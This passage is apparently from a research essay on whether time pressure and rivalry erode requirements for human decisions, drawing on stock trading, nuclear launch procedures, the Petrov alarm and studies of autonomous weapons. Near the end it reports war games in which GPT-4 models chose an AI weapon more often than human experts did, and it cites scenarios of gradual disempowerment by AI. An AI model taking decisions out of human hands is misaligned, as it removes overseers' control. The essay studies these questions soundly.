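IEX, an American stock exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 microseconds. Its own computer receives price changes from other exchanges without this delay, so it can update certain waiting orders before a fast trader can trade at an outdated price. The most common races between traders in London lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, so the delay is more than enough to cancel a typical lead.

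When the SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, it decided that a delay of less than a millisecond still counted as immediate. IEX's quotes were therefore legally protected, unlike the NYSE's quotes in slow mode, and other exchanges could not ignore them. IEX has survived with a few percent of US stock trading, so a single competitor can slow down without going out of business, but only by an amount that no customer would notice. A person needs more than 1,500 times as long as IEX's delay to identify a colored letter and press a button.

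Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, which would go further. An exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then match them all at one price. A trader with a 10-microsecond lead would benefit only if news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. The 17 percent saving in trading costs is a projection from the London data, not a measured result of such auctions.

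If only one exchange adopted such auctions, it would risk the problem the NYSE had in 2010, because impatient traders could go elsewhere between auctions. But a lack of competition does not guarantee that a slower system will last. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years and had no domestic rival in the stocks it listed, yet it switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

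### Trading at night and trading by AI

Longer trading hours could bring back uncoordinated pauses. In November 2024, the SEC approved 24X, an exchange designed to trade stocks 23 hours a day on weekdays, and the NYSE and Nasdaq have also sought longer hours. After the 2020 halts, the trading firm Optiver pointed out in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that coordinated rules did not cover trading outside regular hours. Index futures have their own overnight price limit, which the CME widened from 5 to 7 percent in October 2020, but that limit does not restrict stock trading.

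An exchange that pauses a stock at 3 a.m. may only send sellers to its rivals unless regulators extend the common rules to overnight trading. Fewer people would also be at work to make decisions during the pause. Optiver wants stock and futures markets to coordinate their halts overnight too.

The Market Access Rule already covers orders from AI trading agents, because brokers must check every order they send to an exchange, whether a person or a machine chose it. In 2023, the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, but it withdrew them in June 2025. The proposal would not have required a person to approve trades. Pre-trade limits can stop one faulty agent from repeating Knight's losses, but they would not keep buyers in the market if many agents left at once, as trading firms did in 2010.

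## Nuclear launch: a short decision window and a human decision kept

Nuclear launch is the strongest counterexample to the argument that speed erodes human-decision rules. The best public evidence suggests that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever let a machine order a nuclear strike by itself, even though each faced a real rival, its leaders would have had only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and waiting could have meant losing much of its missile force on the ground.

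### The time a president has

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes less than 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Launching in response takes about two minutes for American ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. That leaves at most 28 minutes before an ICBM launch has to begin, or 18 for a submarine launch. In that time, warning crews have to detect and identify the attack, commanders have to explain the options and their consequences, and the president has to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and make the decision.

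Submarine missiles could leave far less time. The National Security Archive (2019), which collects declassified documents, describes a 1981 Pentagon study in which an attack on American command and communication systems could begin 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time.

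Ten minutes is about nine times as long as a ship's crew has to respond to an Exocet missile, but the crew only has to decide whether to fire an interceptor. In 1975 Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, argued that America's land-based Minuteman missiles alone could cause 80 million Soviet casualties.

### Launch on warning

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. It creates the same pressure as air defense, because people have to act on sensor data before the incoming weapon arrives. But while a Patriot interceptor may stop the incoming missile, launching an ICBM on warning only saves the ICBM from being destroyed in its silo. A country that can retaliate without its silo missiles therefore has much less need to launch quickly.

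American officials long resisted launching nuclear missiles on warning alone. In a study of missile defense from around 1960, National Security Council planners doubted that the country should do so, because missiles cannot be recalled. According to a witness, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a general that the country would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

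In 1968, planners at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, considered a Soviet attack that would trap Minuteman missiles in their silos by exploding warheads overhead. They judged "fire on warning" the best military response but "politically unacceptable". They expected the objections to weaken as sensors improved and presidential procedures became faster.

By October 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch Minuteman missiles under attack, and planners later added bombers and submarine missiles. William Odom, a White House aide, wanted to cancel the option because he thought the warning systems were not good enough. President Reagan then directed that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but should keep Soviet planners uncertain.

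These changes gave the president a faster option without giving anyone else the authority to choose it. The pressure to act quickly changed the war plan but did not transfer the decision to a machine, as the third premise predicts.

### What American presidents delegated

Presidents did delegate some authority over nuclear weapons. In the mid-1950s Eisenhower approved instructions that let commanders use them to defend American territory against air attack. He later extended the instructions to other emergencies in which "the urgency of time and circumstances" did not permit a presidential decision (National Security Archive, 2001). The table gives the main rules as they stood in 1964.

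| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers or missile submarines threaten the United States | Attack them with nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas without consulting the president |
| Soviet forces attack American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attackers if the president is unreachable or defeat is imminent, but not against Soviet territory |
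| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | Order an attack on Soviet territory if the president is unreachable |

Commanders had the most freedom in air defense, where delay could let a bomber through. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) reports that war plans called for widespread use of thousands of air defense weapons against Soviet bombers. Eisenhower considered using nuclear weapons against military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter" than other uses, but he did not want senior commanders to pass their authority down the ranks without specific approval.

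This was predelegation to generals, who, unlike Safeguard's computer, would still have judged the particular attack.

The public knew little about this large exception to the rule. During the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority.

Four years later, Johnson narrowed the exception. Under the existing instructions, code-named "Furtherance", if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the United States would have launched a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. It would have done so even if the attack was accidental or conventional, and regardless of which country was responsible. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response"* (2012), Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change. The new instructions allowed a limited response against the country responsible,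 and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

That is evidence against the fifth premise, because an exception created for emergencies narrowed while the Soviet missile threat grew. The public does not know whether any predelegation survives today.

### The Soviet procedure and Perimeter

Soviet leaders had even less warning time. In the late 1960s, a government commission recommended retaliating only after absorbing an attack, partly because Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough for launch on warning to be practical, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). When the window was too short for a human decision, the planners hardened the silos and designed a force that could retaliate later rather than automating the decision.

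In peacetime, Soviet missile systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After a serious warning, the political and military leadership could hold a conference call and issue a "preliminary command" that enabled the systems. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, usually the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to launch. In the 1980s the Soviet Union prepared to launch while an attack was still under way, but the procedure still relied on detecting explosions.

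Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", was a backup in case the leaders died before giving that second order. It used special missiles to transmit launch orders directly to the silos. The preliminary command authorized a reserve command post to use Perimeter, but only if the post detected nuclear explosions and determined that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post were gone.

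Sources disagree about whether a launch required a decision by people at that post. RAND, an American research organization, describes an automated system that could launch without oversight or real-time orders from national leaders. Podvig writes that Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. Beudot's history review, *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says that three duty officers staffed Perimeter when it entered service in 1985.

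Podvig's account is more convincing because it draws on Soviet documents, but he concedes that no outsider knows how much freedom the operators had. The accounts also overlap, since three officers could launch without an order from national leaders. On Podvig's reading, Perimeter delegated launch authority in advance to surviving officers.

### Petrov and other false alarms

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command center for Soviet early-warning satellites. A computer indicated one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellites' visual images did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported the alarm as false.

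He had other reasons for doubt. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, a real attack would have involved many more missiles, and the satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier. Investigators later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig thinks the usual story, that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, exaggerates the danger. False alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and officers there would probably have recognized this one without Petrov's report. Even if they had believed it, the next step would have been the preliminary command, not a launch.

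This makes Petrov less of a lone hero, but his case still counts against the fourth premise, that supervisors cannot really supervise. He had a second source of evidence and good reason to distrust the computer, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had neither. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent a false order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces, and only one obeyed. That is a good record, although an alert is much less serious than a launch and accounts of such events come mostly from memoirs and interviews.

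Another famous alarm, in January 1995, may have been less dangerous than it seemed. Russian radar detected a scientific rocket from Norway, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* reports that President Yeltsin followed it on his nuclear briefcase until perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. But Podvig notes that no disinterested, knowledgeable source has confirmed that the briefcases were active that day, and cites some evidence that officials only demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day.

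American sensors were unreliable too. In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of radar were false, and that a new satellite might produce one false alarm a year. No nuclear attack ever came, so every warning of one was false, and a machine that launched on warning would have had to reject them all to avoid a mistaken launch.

### Recent commitments to human control

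The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions on nuclear use. Biden repeated this position in October 2024, when he issued a memorandum on AI and national security (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). The word "informing" extends the policy to the warnings and advice a president receives.

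A month later, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*). The statement does not cover the information used to make that decision.

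Congress then made human control national policy in section 1638 of the 2025 defense act. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would add a ban on AI launch decisions.

The most recent commitment is the least clear. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions AI makes. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The broader version might affect automatic air defenses, but the narrower one probably would not. "Involved" could also mean only that a human is on the loop.

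Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). An earlier agreement, reached in September, may be more practical. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). If officials could use such links to ask about a suspicious warning, leaders might not have to rely only on their own sensors.

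### Why the human decision survived

The danger of a mistaken launch is an obvious explanation, and the different treatment of bombers and missiles supports it. Reagan's directive required the United States to be ready to launch bombers on warning, because they could turn back. Officials were much more reluctant to launch missiles on the same evidence. But they had already added the launch-under-attack option in 1979 despite this danger.

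Presidents could wait partly because a submarine hidden at sea can survive a first strike and still retaliate. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study Congress requested, concluded that survivable forces reduce the urgency of a decision. The Soviet military reached a similar conclusion about its mobile land-based missiles. According to one Soviet document, it expected only about 15 percent of the launchers to survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

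But submarines do not remove all the pressure. The United States already had them when it adopted the launch-under-attack option, and they are of little use if an attack prevents the president from sending them orders. That risk is a reason for both predelegation and better communications.

Leaders also like to keep power. The National Security Archive suggests that the 1968 planners thought "fire on warning" politically unacceptable because it would have reduced presidential control. The American predelegation rules fit this explanation fairly well, since most took effect only when the president was unreachable, and a president gives up little power by delegating a decision he would be unable to make. The authority to attack bombers and submarines without consulting the president is an exception, which suggests that presidents would share power when the targets were limited and time was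 very short.

A shared interest among rivals explains much less of the rule's survival. In arms control talks in 1970, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, asked whether governments should fire missiles based on sensors that might be wrong, but the discussion soon ended. In 1975 Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to leave Moscow uncertain. The joint statement with China came half a century later, so it may help preserve the rule but cannot explain how the rule survived until then.

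The best explanation for keeping the human decision is that a mistaken launch would have been catastrophic, and each side could wait without losing the ability to retaliate. So neither side needed its rival's agreement to keep a human decision, contrary to the sixth premise. A ship's crew that waits too long to fire at a missile has no comparable second chance.

### Whether a president really decides

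The main objection to this counterexample is that a president's control may be nominal, since the president would have only a few minutes to choose among options that others have prepared. In 1970 a Pentagon panel thought it possible that no president could be sure an attack was under way until nuclear explosions confirmed it. Eight years later, Pentagon analysts wrote that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Lewis points out in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that a president who has ordered a launch cannot take it back if the alarm proves false.

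This is a serious objection to launch on warning. It is weaker against a decision made after nuclear explosions, when there is physical evidence of an attack and, if enough forces survive, more time to find out who was responsible. Unlike Patriot in automatic mode, which fires if its operator does nothing, nuclear missiles stay in their silos if the president does nothing. An overwhelmed president is therefore dangerous mainly if advisers or procedures push toward approval.

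Chambers and colleagues recommend better-prepared advisers, clearer presentation of information, and conference procedures that do not press the president to decide. They advise keeping the option of a prompt launch because they think it helps deter an attack. As long as that option remains, a false warning could leave a president with less than ten minutes to decide.

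## Whether the cases support a general law

People have kept the decision to launch nuclear weapons despite speed pressure and rivalry. The argument is only that erosion is predictable, so an exception need not refute it. A few vivid cases can make this plausible, but establishing it would require counting how many human-in-the-loop rules failed and how many lasted.

### How supporters state the claim

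The idea dates back to at least 2001, when the US Army War College's journal published Thomas Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) describes operators moving from in the loop to on the loop, and then off it as AI outpaces them.

Anderson and Waxman (2013), in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain how this could happen gradually, with no single step that looks like the end of a rule. They call increasing automation "frankly inevitable" and imagine a small armed robot that scouts ahead of soldiers in a town. At first it alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot starts the attack and the operator can only veto it. A later version fires by itself but asks for permission if it expects too much harm to bystanders.

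Their forecast is more modest than the word "inevitable" suggests. They expect automation to spread everywhere, but think truly autonomous weapons will probably remain rare and appear mainly where reaction speed matters most. The last version of their robot returns the hardest decisions to a person.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue more broadly that in future uncrewed weapons "operational speed will reign supreme" in every domain. A drone that waits for a distant operator is delayed by the radio link and the operator's thinking, so it loses to one that does not wait. They quote Work, who said in 2016, as deputy secretary of defense, that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events moved faster than humans could react, as in cyber warfare. But he admitted that the country might face a competitor "more willing to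 delegate authority to machines than we are."

They also fear that opposing swarms of drones could start a war over a false sign of attack, such as sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame. As a harmless precedent, they cite two booksellers' pricing programs that reacted to each other in 2011 until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. Stock exchanges have an authority that can halt trading for everyone, but states have no equivalent authority above them.

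In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies. They think even incremental progress in AI could erode people's influence over the systems they depend on, through existing trends and incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption. A similar assumption is harder to justify for missile speeds, which have changed in occasional steps.

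All these writers except perhaps Adams and Zweibelson propose remedies. Altmann and Sauer want a ban on autonomous weapons, Anderson and Waxman prefer shared legal standards, and Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation and international coordination. Their forecasts therefore hold only if nobody does enough to stop the trend. This makes the claim hard to test, because a supporter can always attribute a surviving human-in-the-loop rule to some restraint. For a fair test, supporters would have to specify beforehand which restraints count.

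### Why armed forces might keep the decision

The main reason for doubt in Horowitz (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is that armed forces want weapons that work and like to have full control over them, especially the most destructive ones. Leaders also want to choose whether a war escalates. In 2016, for example, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers said that the new B-21 would have a crew because he liked "the man in the loop". Horowitz concedes that Russia may be a large exception. In 2018 President Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, though the vehicle's existence is disputed.

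Altmann and Sauer accept part of this argument. Autonomous weapons could kill friendly troops faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armed forces a reason to keep people in the decision.

Horowitz acknowledges that speed may tempt a country toward predelegation or launch on warning if it expects to lose a fast conventional war before its leaders can think. According to Grauer's *Article Review 137* (2020), Horowitz argued in a 2019 article that an arms race could follow if fear of rivals outweighed officers' unease about unproven weapons. In 2026 Horowitz still saw no evidence that could settle how AI will affect nuclear stability.

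He does predict that countries confident they can retaliate after a first strike will take fewer risks with AI. He also expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and ideally to end up with accurate expectations. Patriot roughly fits this pattern, since the Army was very confident in the system after the 1991 war and, after 2003, taught its crews to question it. If the pattern is common, some erosion of human-in-the-loop requirements is temporary.

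Comparing three harms shows when a rival's choice matters. Let *m* be the expected harm from an automated system's mistakes, *c* the harm from waiting for a person when the rival also waits, and *C* the greater harm from waiting when the rival has automated.

| Harm from automatic mistakes | What a country does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *m* < *c* | Automates whatever the rival does | Defense against an RPG-7 grenade |
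| *c* < *m* < *C* | Automates only if the rival does | The competitor Work worried about |
| *m* > *C* | Keeps the human decision whatever the rival does | Nuclear launch, if enough forces would survive an attack |

Competition erodes the rule only in the middle row. If both countries have automated, then by the sixth premise neither can safely be the only one to restore the human decision. If they restored it together, neither would gain by automating again, but they would have difficulty trusting each other. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy can depend on software alone, which a government could change back minutes after an inspection.

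### Problems with the evidence

Writers often choose cases because a machine took over from people. Suppose 100 rules requiring a human decision existed in 1980 and 20 of them had eroded by 2020. An author might pick five of those 20 and find erosion every time, even though the other 80 had survived. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) opens with two examples of machines acting where people are too slow, an automatic defense against rocket-propelled grenades and the Auto-Special mode of Aegis. Both defend against incoming munitions, where the case for automation is easiest to make.

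Accident reports create a similar bias, because investigators study the shots that went wrong. A count based on documents would have the opposite bias, because it would treat human-in-the-loop requirements that had eroded in practice as intact.

The cases are also connected. The American exchanges that dropped their limits on automated orders had the same regulator, and some cited the others' repeals, so they are closer to one case than to several. Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, and the captain of the Vincennes worked under orders that the Navy had revised after the attack on the Stark. Even if five independent rules had all eroded, they would be weak evidence for a general law. If each rule had only a 55 percent chance of eroding, all five would erode about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

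Most of the evidence is American, partly because American agencies publish their investigations and rule changes. Armed forces elsewhere may have weakened more rules in secret, or may never have wanted so much automation. Bode and Watts's catalog covers many countries, but it mostly lists what the systems can do.

The automated decisions in these cases also mostly concern munitions or trading orders. Altmann and Sauer consider existing automatic defenses only precursors of autonomous weapons, because they repeat programmed actions against objects in fairly orderly surroundings. The erosion of human control in that setting is weak evidence that the same would happen with attacks on people. By 2013 remotely piloted aircraft made up almost a third of the US Air Force's fleet, according to Anderson and Waxman, but a person still fired every weapon and there were no known plans to change that.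 Their targets usually left more time for a decision than an incoming missile does, so this case cannot settle whether there is a general law either.

Anderson and Waxman come closest to a historical comparison in a 2012 essay for the Hoover Institution. They note that bans on submarines and military aircraft eroded because the weapons were so useful, while the ban on poison gas largely held. But three famous bans are not a representative sample, and each restricted a kind of weapon rather than specifying who must decide to use it.

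### Other explanations

A grenade fired at a tank can arrive too soon for a human to approve the defense, even if no rivals are racing to act faster. Saving on staff would also remove human approval, but for a different reason. Altmann and Sauer, who stress speed more than most, also describe military automation as part of a long trend to replace labor with capital. Jamming is another reason to let a drone decide, even when there is plenty of time, because it can cut the drone's link to its operator.

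Ding's *Machine Failing* blames military accidents on the way armed forces buy software. Two older theories focus on what happens after a weapon enters service. One holds that accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, and the other holds that well-run organizations can prevent them. Ding instead focuses on decisions made during development, citing a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions were made at the concept stage, long before operators usually get to comment.

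Besides the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, Ding examines the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Nobody was attacking the ship, so a missile's speed cannot explain the accident. As a contrast, Ding describes software for the 2021 Kabul airlift that developers repeatedly improved by working with its users.

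This explains well why supervisors fail, and it suggests a remedy. It explains less well why authority moved to the machine, and Ding's four cases, like everyone else's, are not a random sample. The two explanations may also be connected, because competition could cause the bad procurement. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that armed forces that regard speed as necessary for survival may field systems before they understand their limits.

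Ideas about war may also matter. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* attributes the pursuit of speed through automation to a philosophy that began in the American military and later spread to government and industry. It calls the result a choice that was "not fated". Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* also denies that war run by AI agents is inevitable. If they are right, armed forces with a different philosophy should automate less under the same time pressure. The record is mostly American, so it can't show whether they do.

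### War games and simulations

An experiment could avoid many of these problems by varying only the time pressure. The nearest example is a war game by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, which advised the president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. An American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats. Each team recommended a response and set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon, which is a decision about predelegation.

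The researchers randomly told teams that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained. Neither significantly affected the human teams' choices. In the second part, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The teams' responses then depended on whether China was trying to escalate.

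The first result counts slightly against Horowitz's argument. If decision-makers hold back because they want weapons that work, poor accuracy should have made them more cautious. But the game was small enough that if 30 percent of 24 teams chose automatic fire in one condition and 60 percent of 24 in the other, a standard test would miss the difference nearly half the time. The players were also advising a fictional president, not defending a ship with seconds to decide. Time pressure did not vary, so the game cannot show whether speed makes people hand the decision to a machine.

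OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game. They chose the AI weapon more often than people did, but only for automated targeting, and they were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. Those models are now old, but *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer ones in simulated nuclear crises. Both studies help show how models behave once they have a role, but people decide whether to give them that role.

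Other work analyzes speed without testing people's choices. Leys constructs five scenarios in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* in which autonomous weapons might change the course of a crisis. Budish and colleagues' model explains why trading firms buy speed that leaves them all worse off, but it doesn't include a human decision that speed could remove.

A better war game would give some teams 15 seconds and others two minutes to respond to the same attack. It would also tell half the teams in each group that their opponent had automated. If only the short time limit led teams to choose automatic fire, the physical limit on response time would be the better explanation. If hearing about the opponent led even teams with two minutes to choose it, that would be direct evidence that competition erodes the human role in the decision.

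### What a fair test would look like

A historical test should begin with a list of rules compiled by someone who does not know what later happened to them. The researcher could pick a year, say 1985, and search every available statute, directive, field manual and exchange rulebook from that year for requirements that a person approve an action. The list should cover several countries and include slow activities as well as fast ones. Rules copied from one another would count as a single case.

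The researcher would then separately record how long people had to decide in 1985, whether a rival could gain by acting sooner, how early operators could comment on the software, any staff shortages, and the risk of jamming.

The loss of a written requirement is fairly easy to code. Two people working separately could record when a rule gained an exception, became optional, disappeared or was later restored. The dates matter because a study of Patriot that ended in 2002 would find a rule reversed but miss the partial restoration of the human decision over the next 15 years.

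To tell whether people have lost control in practice, researchers would need to know how often a person approved each action, how long that person had, and what information they had besides the machine's recommendation. Altmann and Sauer propose tamper-resistant recorders, which they call "glass boxes", to store all the data that pass between a weapon and its operator. The recorders are meant for checking compliance with a treaty, but they would also provide much of the information researchers need. Trainers could also include false targets in drills. A crew that approved 95 of 100 false targets would have only nominal control, even if the manual required its consent.

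The table shows how different results might be read, using invented rates of loss over 20 years.

| Fast, with a rival | Fast, no rival | Slow | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 30% | Speed competition erodes the rules |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | Short decision windows are enough |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | A general trend, such as staff savings or cheaper computers |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | Most rules survive, even under pressure |

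Only the first row would support the argument as its supporters state it. The threshold is a matter of judgment, but "predictably" should mean that well over half the rules fail where speed and rivalry are both strong, and clearly fewer fail elsewhere. With 50 independent rules in each group, the 40-point gap in the first row would have a margin of error of about 18 points. With 12 in each, the margin would be about 37 points, and the gap would be barely distinguishable from chance.

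Finding 150 independent rules from 1985 may be impossible, and any researcher would already know what happened to the famous ones. Supporters and skeptics of a general law could avoid this hindsight problem by listing today's rules and each predicting which will have eroded by 2036. The list could include the 1987 statute on boost-phase defenses and the limits on the Pentagon's exemption for automatic defenses.
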